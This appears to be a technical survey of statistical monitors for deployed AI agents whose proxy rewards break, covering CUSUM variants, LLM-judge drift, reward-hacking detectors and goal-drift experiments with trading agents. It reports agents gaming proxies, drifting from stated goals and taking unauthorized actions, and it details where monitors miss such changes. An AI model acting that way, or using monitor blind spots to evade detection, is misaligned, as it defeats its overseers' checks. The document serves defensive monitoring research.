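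Shiryaev's formulation is Bayesian and treats the change point as random. In the usual version, each audit has the same small probability ρ of being the first one after the change. After each audit, the monitor updates the probability p that the change has happened:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

where L is the likelihood ratio of the new result. The alarm goes off when p reaches 1 − α, so at that point the probability that nothing has changed is at most α. With known distributions and a constant ρ, this *Shiryaev procedure* has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. As ρ shrinks to zero, it turns into the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

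The estimated probability that a change has occurred depends heavily on ρ. After the ten audits in the table, it is about 35 per cent if ρ is 1 in 1,000, but only 5 per cent if ρ is 1 in 10,000. The first-order approximation for the delay is ln(1/α) / (D(f₁‖f₀) + |ln(1 − ρ)|), which can underestimate the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a stream whose mean rose from 0 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and ρ at 0.01. An alarm at p = 0.99 had a false-alarm probability of 0.56 per cent and an average delay of 13.9 observations, while the formula gives 9.

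Halme and Koivunen compared the procedures by setting each one to a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 and raising the mean of a stream by half a standard deviation. The CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the start. When the change came later, the Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev procedures detected it faster.

The right formulation for a deployment depends on what determines when the proxy breaks. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result of Moustakides that treats the change point as the choice of an adversary. Lorden's delay is the relevant one if the adversary can see the monitored data, and Pollak's if it knows only how well the alarm performs. Lorden's criterion can apply even without malice, because an agent that breaks its own proxy, like the one in Monster Gridworld, may also affect the monitored data beforehand. Pollak's criterion is a better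 fit for a product launch whose date is unrelated to recent audits. Shiryaev's formulation is appropriate if the company has enough records of past launches to estimate how often one breaks the proxy.

*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) lists two further formulations, the generalized Bayesian and the multi-cyclic. In the multi-cyclic formulation, the monitor restarts after every false alarm and the real change comes only after many restarts. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the best choice for this formulation, which suits an agent that will run for years.

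The managers of a pilot with a fixed end date may instead want a low probability of any false alarm. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) limit the probability of a false alarm before the end. They also replace the average delay with *latency*, a number of observations that the delay will very probably stay below, no matter when the change occurs. This matters if an occasional very late alarm would be disastrous.

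Suppose the pilot lasts 10,000 audits and its managers accept a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Huang and Veeravalli's argument implies that a CUSUM threshold of ln(10,000/0.01) = 13.8 is enough, which gives a first-order average delay of about 99 audits instead of 66.

If nobody knows how long the monitor will run, no fixed threshold can keep the chance of a false alarm low, so Huang and Veeravalli raise the threshold slowly. At observation n it is ln(ζ(r)nʳ/δ), where δ is the permitted value of that chance, r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/iʳ over all positive whole numbers i. They prove that the latency then grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and that no detector can improve on that rate. Their simulations, with horizons from 5,000 to 100,000 observations, showed the same growth, although the latencies were well above the theoretical minimum.

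### A fleet of agents

Suppose the company runs 1,000 agents, each with its own CUSUM and 10 audits a day. With γ at 10,000 audits, each agent produces a false alarm about once in 1,000 days, so the fleet produces about one a day. If each agent has a real break once in 10,000 days, the fleet has one every ten days, and about one alarm in eleven is real.

Staff who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may stop looking carefully. Raising γ to 100,000 audits cuts false alarms to one every ten days, so about half of all alarms are real. To first order, this delays detection of the large break by the 16 extra audits worked out above, or 1.6 days per agent. The delay for the small break grows much more, from about 1,750 audits to about 3,900.

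Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a guarantee on the share of alarms that are false conflicts with a finite mean time to false alarm. If no agent ever breaks, the first alarm will still come eventually, even if it takes 10,000 observations on average, and every agent it flags will be a false discovery. The one-in-eleven figure therefore depends on the assumed rate of real breaks, and no threshold can guarantee it.

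Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting *error over patience* instead, which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. Suppose the company wants at most 10 per cent of the flagged agents to be false discoveries, on average, and expects to monitor for up to 100 days before it acts on a report. It would set the limit to 0.1/100, or 0.001 per day. The limit holds even if staff use the data to decide when to stop and report. One of their procedures also lets strong evidence about several agents lower the threshold for flagging others. In simulations with fixed change points, it reported more real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM adjusted for monitoring time.

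When the agents are copies of one model, a product change may break all of them at once. The company can then pool its 10,000 daily audits into a single CUSUM. With γ at 10,000, this also gives one false alarm a day, but it detects the large break in about 66 audits, or around ten minutes if audits run day and night. A separate CUSUM for each agent would take about 6.6 days on average. Pooling doesn't help if only one agent breaks, because the fleet's share of unsolved tickets rises only from 5 to 5.015 per cent. Halme and Koivunen describe a compromise that adds up the agents' separate CUSUMs and allows for agents breaking at different times.

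### Choosing γ from the costs

The company still has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Let c be the cost of investigating a false alarm, H the harm done between one audit and the next while a break goes undetected, and ρ the probability of a break at each audit. If the monitor restarts after each false alarm, false alarms come at a rate of 1/γ, and the average cost per audit is roughly

c/γ + ρH ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

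The first term falls as γ rises and the second term grows. Their sum is smallest when

γ = cD(f₁‖f₀) / (ρH)

In the earlier example of the single support agent with 20 audits a day, the large break leaves 7.5 more problems unsolved in every 50 tickets. If each unsolved problem costs $20, H is $150. If an inquiry costs $3,000, a false alarm then costs as much as 20 audits of delay. With one break in 10,000 audits on average, the best γ is about 28,000 audits, and the first-order delay is 73 audits.

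The exact choice of γ makes little difference, since setting it to 10,000 or 100,000 instead raises the total cost by less than 7 per cent. If each unsolved problem cost $200, the best γ would fall tenfold, but the delay would only shorten to 57 audits. Doubling the number of audits, by contrast, halves the number of tickets that pass before the alarm, so a company facing high losses gains more from extra audits than from a more sensitive threshold. The formula relies on the first-order delay, so for small breaks the company should use the small-change formulas and find the minimum numerically.

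The company can also skip audits while a break seems unlikely. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of the Shiryaev procedure that stops taking observations while the probability of a change is below a second, lower threshold. The probability keeps rising during the pause, because a break could come at any time, and observation resumes once it crosses that threshold. With normally distributed data and a moderate limit on false alarms, this cut the observations taken before the change by more than half, and the delay stayed within 10 per cent of the original procedure's. The method needs a believable value of ρ, however, because ρ alone determines how long the pauses last.

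These calculations assume that each day of delay does the same amount of harm. If the harm compounds, as it did with the tree-chopping agent, one long delay does far more harm than several short ones. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's solution for a penalty that grows by a factor β with each observation, which adds ln β to every score in the CUSUM. For the support agent, a factor of 1.05 adds 0.049 to each score, so before the change the sum drifts down by 0.045 per audit instead of 0.094. At a factor of about 1.10 the drift disappears, and the sum no longer tends to return to zero while the agent is working normally.

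## Monitoring outcomes: audits, rewards and judges

The delays calculated so far assume that audit results are independent and correct, and that the company can run 20 audits a day. Real outcome signals meet these conditions to varying degrees. Some deployed agents still receive the reward they were trained on. For others, the company has only a few audits, a model's estimates for the unaudited cases, or scores from a language model acting as a judge.

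### A reward that still arrives after deployment

When an agent controls a machine, its reward may be calculated from sensor readings at every step. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) looks for drops in such a reward after the agent has stopped learning. The three simulated tasks were holding a pole upright (Pendulum), making a two-dimensional cheetah run fast (HalfCheetah) and walking without falling (Humanoid). Rewards within an episode were far from independent. In HalfCheetah, they stayed correlated for hundreds of steps and their variance kept changing, whereas a standard CUSUM test assumes independent observations from a single distribution.

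Separate episodes are independent, however, so Greenberg and Mannor treat a whole episode of T rewards as one observation with T components. From reference episodes they estimate the covariance matrix Σ₀, which records how much the reward at each step varies and how it moves with the rewards at other steps. Their test adds up the rewards using the weights

w = 1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones, and it reports a decline when the weighted sum falls below a threshold. If the steps are independent, each weight is one divided by the variance at that step, so steady rewards count for more. When the rewards are normally distributed and every step loses the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the loss more often. Without normality, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain mean over long stretches of data.

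Suppose an episode has two independent steps, whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted sum falls by a full standard deviation, so detecting the drop equally well with the plain sum takes about 25 times as many episodes. The imbalance was far greater in Pendulum, where the variance differed between steps by a factor of up to 100,000.

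To set the threshold for repeated testing, Greenberg and Mannor use a bootstrap, which simulates new data by resampling old data. They draw episodes at random from the reference set, keeping each one whole to preserve the correlations within it, and join them into a simulated run. They then apply the test at every point where the real monitor would, and record the smallest p-value. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold that would have raised an alarm in 5 per cent of the runs. A run lasted 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid and 50 in HalfCheetah. If false alarms come at a constant rate, the mean time to a false alarm is about 600 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid and 1,000 in HalfCheetah.

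False alarms stayed close to 5 per cent in all three tasks. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the reward's penalty for each action, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, the CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a shift in several averages at once) mostly missed it. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed even a tripling of the penalty. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, these standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added mostly noise.

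The higher action cost is the scenario most like a proxy break, because the agent observes and does the same things as before and only the reward falls. In other scenarios, such as a heavier body, the agent becomes worse at its task. Both cases raise the same alarm, so somebody still has to find out why the reward fell.

The weights reflect how steady each reward is, which may have little to do with how much that reward matters. When the pole in Pendulum became longer, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted test failed. When the pole became shorter, the test could raise an alarm even though the average reward had gone up. Running the weighted test alongside the plain mean gave reasonable results in every scenario, with a small loss of sensitivity.

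No choice of weights helps if the reward does not measure the intended goal, as when the support company records closed tickets because they are easy to count.

### Correlating the proxy with the goal

If a system records both the proxy and the intended goal, a monitor can check whether they are still correlated. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) include such a check among the six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The check calculates the correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective in sliding windows of 50 time steps, and flags an episode if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. They tested it on 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts. About 79 per cent of the episodes it flagged were real cases, and it caught 83 per cent of the real cases.

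This check can help distinguish an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal from one that has lost skill. An agent that loses skill tends to do worse on both measures, which can remain correlated, whereas the measures diverge when a proxy stops tracking the intended goal.

A correlation calculated from 50 observations is noisy, though. For n independent, normally distributed pairs, its standard error is roughly

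(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

With 50 pairs, this gives 0.36/7, or about 0.05, at r = 0.8, and 1/7, or about 0.14, at r = 0. If the true correlation is 0.8, the measured value will therefore almost never drop to 0.3 by chance, and if the true correlation falls to zero, the alarm will go off in about 98 per cent of windows.

Consecutive time steps, such as those in HalfCheetah, are rarely independent. If each series has a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, 50 steps carry about as much information as five independent pairs. The standard error at r = 0 then rises from 0.14 to about 0.44, which is nearly as large as the drop the detector is designed to flag.

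The detector would also miss many partial breaks. The product change in the support example lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67, a drop less than half as large as an alarm requires. A more sensitive trigger would catch this change but cause more false alarms, since the monitor tests a new window after every ticket.

Precision would probably be lower in deployment too. The experts found reward hacking in 21 per cent of the labelled episodes, and 31 per cent of those cases were of the type this detector targets. If the error rates stayed the same but there were one real case per 1,000 episodes, only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

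The main obstacle is that the method requires measuring the true objective at every step. A company with these measurements for its support agent could run a CUSUM directly on the share of closed tickets that are solved. The correlation would then be more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising one.

### Stretching scarce audits with cheap predictions

With one audit per 50 closed tickets, 49 go unchecked. A cheap model could read those tickets and guess which problems remain unsolved, and the audits could then be used to correct its bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the current loss as

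η × (average predicted loss on unaudited cases) + (average true loss on audited cases) − η × (average predicted loss on audited cases)

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. Suppose that η is 1 and that the model marks 12 per cent of the unaudited tickets as unsolved. Among 200 audited tickets, it marks 22 as unsolved, or 11 per cent, while the audits find 30, or 15 per cent. The estimate is 12 + 15 − 11 = 16 per cent. It is unbiased however poor the model's guesses are, provided that the monitor sets η using only earlier data.

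Better guesses make the estimate more precise. With n audited cases, N unaudited ones and the best value of η, the variance is that of the audits alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true losses. At one audit per 50 tickets, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance almost in half, which is worth nearly as much as doubling the number of audits. A correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9 per cent.

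The monitor calculates a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment, with a chosen probability that the bound holds at all times. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss plus a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the tolerated level, the probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs. Most of the experiments set this limit at 25 per cent. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the predictor's accuracy or the form of the shift.

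In those experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. An image classifier was given increasingly noisy pictures, and its average loss passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 when the monitor used labels alone. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. A small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. In the two tests, predictions shortened the delay between the loss passing the limit and the alarm by 12 to 20 per cent. With a stronger predictor, GPT-4.1, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450.

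However, averaging over the whole history can make the monitor very slow. Suppose the support agent has gone through 10,000 audits with 5 per cent of tickets unsolved, and the company tolerates 10 per cent. If the unsolved share then jumps to 20 per cent, the true average takes another 5,000 audits to pass 10 per cent, or 250 days at 20 audits a day. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

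A proxy break may also violate the assumption that the audited cases are a random sample with true labels. Customers who have given up may not answer the auditor. If 20 per cent of customers have unsolved problems, and auditors reach 40 per cent of them but 90 per cent of the rest, the audit will show an unsolved share of only 10 per cent. Predictions can correct this bias only if they are accurate, and a model trained before the product change may still predict that the old advice works.

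### Doing without audits

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) developed a method that needs labels only before deployment. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each case. Since these predictions are imprecise, the monitor uses them only to flag cases whose predicted error is above a threshold. They use labelled data to choose both this threshold and the size at which an error counts as large, so that the monitor catches as many large errors as possible while false flags stay below 20 per cent of all flags.

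After deployment, the monitor calculates a lower bound on the share of cases with large errors:

(share of cases flagged now) − (share of cases flagged wrongly before deployment) − (margins for sampling error)

It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of large errors before deployment, plus any tolerance. A more sensitive version compares this bound with the share of cases that were both flagged and truly large errors before deployment. The probability of any false alarm stays below a chosen limit as long as wrongly flagged cases do not make up a larger share of all cases than before deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held for only about half of their shifts, although the violations were usually smaller than one percentage point.

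In one set of experiments, researchers removed groups of cases from the training data of four tabular datasets and gradually brought them back after deployment. The error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30 per cent of the variance in the errors. Even so, the more sensitive version of the monitor detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

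Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 data from individual American states and tested them on other states and later years. Their monitor caught 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, and about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. One plausible reason for the drop is that the earlier experiments removed the groups only from the main model's training data. The error predictor could therefore use labelled examples from those groups to learn where the main model would fail, but a company launching a new product has no such examples.

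The guarantee does not limit missed alarms, which are a bigger worry than false ones when a proxy breaks. After a hidden change, the error predictor flags the same share of tickets as before, so the monitor can miss the change. The monitor may also raise a false alarm if customers describe a new feature in words that the predictor associates with failure, even though the agent solves their problems.

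### Breaks confined to one kind of ticket

An overall average can hide a severe break in a small category. Suppose billing questions make up a tenth of closed tickets and their unsolved share rises from 5 to 35 per cent, while other tickets are unaffected. The overall share rises only from 5 to 8 per cent. With a threshold of 9.21, a CUSUM on all audits takes about 1,140 audits to detect this, even if its designers knew the new rate in advance. A CUSUM on billing tickets alone takes about 21 billing audits, or about 210 audits across all categories. At 20 audits a day, *stratified monitoring*, which tracks each category separately, cuts the delay from 57 days to 11.

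A monitor can run one CUSUM per category with the same threshold as a single CUSUM and keep the same lower bound on the mean time to false alarm, because each audit updates only one of the sums. A monitor that instead limits the probability of any false alarm has to divide that probability among the categories.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested stratified monitoring on AI assistants' answers, which language models scored for five qualities across six topics. A cheap judge scored every answer, and a stronger, more expensive one scored a random sample. Li then simulated a decline only in the helpfulness of creative writing, using answers that the cheap judge continued to overrate.

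When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, whether the strong judge scored 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the answers. Monitoring each topic separately detected the decline in nearly three quarters of runs when the judge scored 30 per cent of the answers, and in half of runs when it scored 20 per cent. When the judge scored only 10 per cent, there were too few reliable scores, and separate monitoring detected the decline in just 2 per cent of runs.

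The categories also have to match where the proxy stops tracking the goal. A company that suspects its agent of closing billing tickets without fixing the fault can monitor those tickets separately. But if the tickets where the proxy and the goal diverge are spread evenly across topics, dividing the audits by topic only slows detection.

### When the judge changes

A language-model judge can also change, because its provider may install a new version or someone may edit its scoring instructions. A fall in scores could therefore mean that the product got worse or that the judge got harsher. To distinguish the two, Li uses an *anchor set*, a collection of answers with human scores that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the answers and human scores stay fixed, a lasting shift in the gap between the human scores and the judge's must come from the judge.

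Li runs two betting processes. One bets that the product has become worse, using the scores of new answers, and the other bets that the judge has changed, using the anchors. Each bet starts with a wealth of 1. For an anchor whose scores run from 0 to 1, the monitor calculates

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(baseline gap − gap)

to bet on a harsher judge, or by the same expression with a minus sign to bet on a more lenient one. The baseline is the original judge's average gap, and the monitor chooses the stake λ from past results. If the judge has not changed, the factor averages 1, and the wealth has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. With five qualities and two directions there are ten such bets, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever being false.

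If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product has changed. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the product monitor's alarm (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge has changed.

The main experiments used 200 anchors, and the judge scored one for every five new answers. Each run had 1,200 answers, with a change after the 300th. In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most qualities. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 answers. The runs were simulated streams with the same version change, so they do not show how the method would handle other updates. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it identified the change in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the rest. With only 50 anchors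 and one scored for every 20 answers, it identified the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

As Li notes, that test provides little evidence about whether the two causes can be told apart, because the product monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge cannot trigger it. In a harder test, the original judge was given a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15. In half of the 120 runs, the product also became worse at the same time. With a guard window of 50 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product alone in 29 runs. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, the wider window reduced the errors from 5 to none.

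Li also evaluated a rolling z-test, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. After every anchor score, it compares the recent average gap with the baseline at a 5 per cent significance level. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing changed, and in 67 per cent for the summaries. The betting process did so in 3 per cent. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, had a false alarm rate of 8 per cent after Li calibrated it on streams without a change, but it detected the new judge version in only 8 per cent of runs.

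If the product and the judge change together, the method may not report a real proxy break until the company recalibrates the judge. When both alarms fall within the guard window, the verdict is always that the judge has changed, because its scores can no longer be trusted as evidence about the product. This could easily happen if the company updates its support agent and its judge on the same day.

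Anchors also show only whether the judge's standards have changed, not whether they are right. After a hidden change, a judge that reads only the transcripts may still approve the old advice while scoring the anchors as before, so neither betting process would detect the break. Li recommends refreshing the human labels periodically, but people who grade only transcripts could make the same mistake as the judge. The company therefore still needs some audits.

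## Monitoring inputs and behaviour when the goal is not observed

The support company can audit only 20 tickets a day, but it records every message its agent reads and every action the agent takes. A monitor that uses these records gets evidence from all 1,000 tickets closed each day, without waiting for an auditor. But the records don't directly show whether the customer's problem went away.

### Signals that arrive with every ticket

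A monitor can track what the agent observes, such as the share of messages about billing, or how often the agent takes each action, such as sending a help article. It can also use a model of the agent's environment to predict what follows each action, such as the customer's next message, and measure the prediction errors. With language-model agents, a monitor can check tool calls, such as account look-ups and refunds, and judge whether the steps so far still serve the objective in the agent's instructions.

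Each ticket carries little evidence, but there are many tickets. Suppose the product change brings in more billing faults, and the share of tickets in which the agent sends a help article rises from 40 to 45 per cent. The KL divergence is about 0.005 per ticket, compared with 0.14 per audit. To match the audit monitor's limit of one false alarm in 500 days, γ must be 500,000 tickets. This gives a first-order delay of about 2,550 tickets, compared with about 3,300 for the audit monitor.

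A small shift in a signal that takes no extra work to collect can raise an alarm sooner than a large shift in one that takes a lot of work. But the alarm shows only that the agent is sending more articles, which does no harm if the articles help the people who receive them.

### DEXTER and its CUSUM variant

Most work on such monitors for reinforcement-learning agents is called *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognizing situations unlike those in training. A common method scores each step by a learned model's error in predicting the next state. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that this method misses faults that unfold over several steps, such as a smudge on a camera lens that biases a series of readings.

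The detector DEXTER takes the last ten values of each number the agent observes and calculates many features from them, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between values a few steps apart. An isolation forest then converts the features into an anomaly score. It repeatedly splits normal data at random places and gives a high score to any point that ends up alone after only a few splits. DEXTER averages the scores across all the numbers.

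The CUSUM variant, DEXTER+C, adds up these scores over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average score on normal data. The threshold comes from the highest totals reached in normal episodes, and the target is a false alarm in 1 per cent of episodes.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested the detectors on noise whose successive values became correlated partway through an episode, while its size stayed the same. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a step after the change gets a higher anomaly score than a step before it (0.5 is chance). In the simplest test, where the agent observed only noise, DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on two kinds of correlation. PEDM, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, scored 0.51 and 0.50. DEXTER+C took 20 and 28 steps on average to raise an alarm, while a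 CUSUM on PEDM's scores raised no alarms in the 200-step episodes.

The order was reversed for severe, sudden faults. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM with a CUSUM detected them in one to three steps, while DEXTER+C took 50 or more and missed one type entirely.

DEXTER+C would need adjusting before a company could run it continuously. It subtracts Ā from each score, so normal scores then average zero and the sum tends to rise over a long run, whereas normal results lower the sum in the CUSUM on audits. If the scores are independent, a threshold with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in 200 steps gives a false alarm after about 1,600 steps on average, compared with 20,000 if the false-alarm rate were constant. Subtracting a little more than Ā from each score fixes this. The published pseudocode also omits the reset to zero when it calculates the threshold, which would set the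 threshold too low.

DEXTER's many features may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces all 794 with the average of the last ten values and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others. On the tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER's AUROC in 17 of 24 settings, and training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. On an older set of faults, it usually tied or did slightly worse. The comparison uses AUROC, so it does not show which detector would raise an alarm sooner.

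### A good ranking and a late alarm

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander and found that AUROC and delay can diverge widely. In this simulation, an agent lands a small craft by firing one of three engines or none. It observes eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent was already good at the task and did not learn further.

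Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and introduced each of nine faults into 20 others. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it. Five faults altered the recorded observations after the flight, for example by adding noise or delaying them. The other four acted during the flight, for example by jamming an engine control, so they also changed where the craft went.

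The AUROC here compares each step after the fault began with the same step of a normal run, because some scores rise during any flight. One detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81 in flights without a fault.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a sliding window | 0.839 | 49 |
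| Kernel density | How rare the state is in normal data | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the data from a compressed version | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average, scaled by normal variation | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 262 |
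| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a normal average | 0.495 | 146 |

The figures are averages over the nine faults, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. PEDM has the best AUROC. It also has the longest delay, because its alarm threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data, and its scores usually rose after a fault but often stayed below that threshold. When a fault multiplied the craft's movements by a constant factor, PEDM had a delay of 297 steps and an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 27 steps and 0.90 for the time-series detector.

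The delays can't be compared fairly, though, because Mittag and colleagues did not set the detectors to the same false-alarm rate. An alarm that went off at random on 1 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of seven of the eight detectors, but it would also go off before the fault in 81 per cent of runs. False alarms may likewise explain some of the time-series detector's speed. On average, it raised an alarm 73 steps after the observations became delayed, although its AUROC for that fault was only 0.53.

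### Why the CUSUM ranked at chance

Page's CUSUM is optimal when it sums the correct log-likelihood ratios, so an AUROC of 0.495 needs explaining. The choice of alarm threshold cannot explain it, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

The metric puts a CUSUM at some disadvantage because it counts every step after the fault, including the early ones when the sum is still building up. But if the sum did no better than chance for the first 50 steps and then stayed above its normal level for the other 284, the AUROC would still be about 0.92.

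The choice of statistic is a more likely cause. Mittag and colleagues list several quantities that their CUSUM could accumulate, including errors in the state, the reward or a model's predictions, but don't say which one they used. They describe a one-sided sum, which detects only increases. If a fault made the quantity fall, the sum would be lower than in a normal run.

Their other results suggest that this happened. For one fault, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of faulty steps flagged only 12.7 per cent of normal ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.83. The average across all nine faults was 0.495, so the other eight must average 0.45 or less, which is worse than guessing. A second sum that tracked decreases might have caught some of them.

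Calibration probably also contributed. The CUSUM measures deviations from one fixed average, but a craft in flight produces different readings from one resting on the ground. Even in normal runs, the sum tended to be higher after step 166 than before it.

The result is therefore evidence against one input and one baseline, in one environment with one trained agent. It is weak evidence about CUSUMs in general, and DEXTER+C shows that the same kind of sum can work well with better scores. Mittag and colleagues present the LunarLander figures as a worked example of their framework.

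### Sensor faults and proxy breaks

The name of one of the nine faults, "correlation break", sounds like the subject of this report. This fault separately shuffles the values of some of the eight observed numbers across time. Each number keeps its usual distribution, but the craft's recorded position no longer fits its recorded velocity. The time-series detector caught this at once, with an AUROC of 0.999.

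A proxy break, by contrast, can happen while every sensor works. Suppose the agent had learned to land at a certain spot because the landing pad was always there. If someone moved the pad and the eight numbers did not include its position, the agent would fly as before. A detector that reads only those numbers and the agent's actions would find nothing unusual.

One fault alters the craft's movement only when the main engine fires. It is the fault most like a hidden change in customer support, because the agent takes a familiar action in a familiar situation and the action has a different effect. It was also the hardest of the nine faults to detect. PEDM had the best AUROC, at 0.64, but never raised an alarm. Detection also depended on the size of the change. For a fault that altered every movement, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.61 for the mildest version to 0.93 for the strongest.

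### Drift from a stated goal

An agent built on a language model usually has its goal written in its instructions, so a monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with those instructions. *Goal drift* means that the agent's behaviour departs from this stated goal. Arike and colleagues studied goal drift in 2025 with a simulated stock-trading task. Several agents drifted, mostly because they continued patterns already in their context.

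Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent manages a portfolio with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and no investment serves both goals. Market data, news and messages from stakeholders push it towards the other goal. The drift score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

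If the agent has invested all its money, this is the share in the wrong stocks. Menon and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profit, while the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

In a follow-up test, GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps before a newer model took over for ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when run alone, usually drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In a related test, the agent was instructed to minimize emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Many of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks bought earlier.

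Unclear instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the model already held.

These experiments produce a score at every step but have no alarm rule, so they measure how much agents drift, not how soon a monitor would detect the drift. A CUSUM could use the score, but if its baseline came from the first steps after a takeover, it would count inherited drift as normal.

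The score also depends on knowing which stocks serve which goal. In customer support, that would mean knowing which replies solve problems, and the company doesn't know that after a product change.

### Monitoring a trajectory step by step

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a monitor for agents whose individual steps all look reasonable but add up to something other than the assigned task. A language model first lists what the task requires. After each step, the model fills in a form with questions such as whether the action fits the agent's role and what evidence supports it. Fixed formulas convert the answers into three deviation scores from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent is within its authority (Role), whether it is still pursuing the task (Goal) and whether its actions rest on what it has observed (Evidence).

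The monitor combines these deviations into one score uₜ, with nearly equal weights and a supplement when all three are high. It then keeps a running total:

sₜ = 0.85 sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The monitor reduces the weight of old evidence by 15 per cent at each step, whereas a CUSUM discards it by resetting to zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 0.65, though some combinations of answers can trigger the alarm sooner. In one example, an agent adjusting a browser's security settings followed the task for four steps, and the total stayed at 0.02. At the fifth step the agent added an unauthorized action, and the total rose to 0.94.

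He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 trajectories, averaging about eight steps, from computer use, financial analysis and hospital records. In 80 trajectories the agent did its task properly. In 81 it began properly and then received an instruction that made it drift. With either GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the F1 score for drift was above 93 per cent in all three areas. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts caught.)

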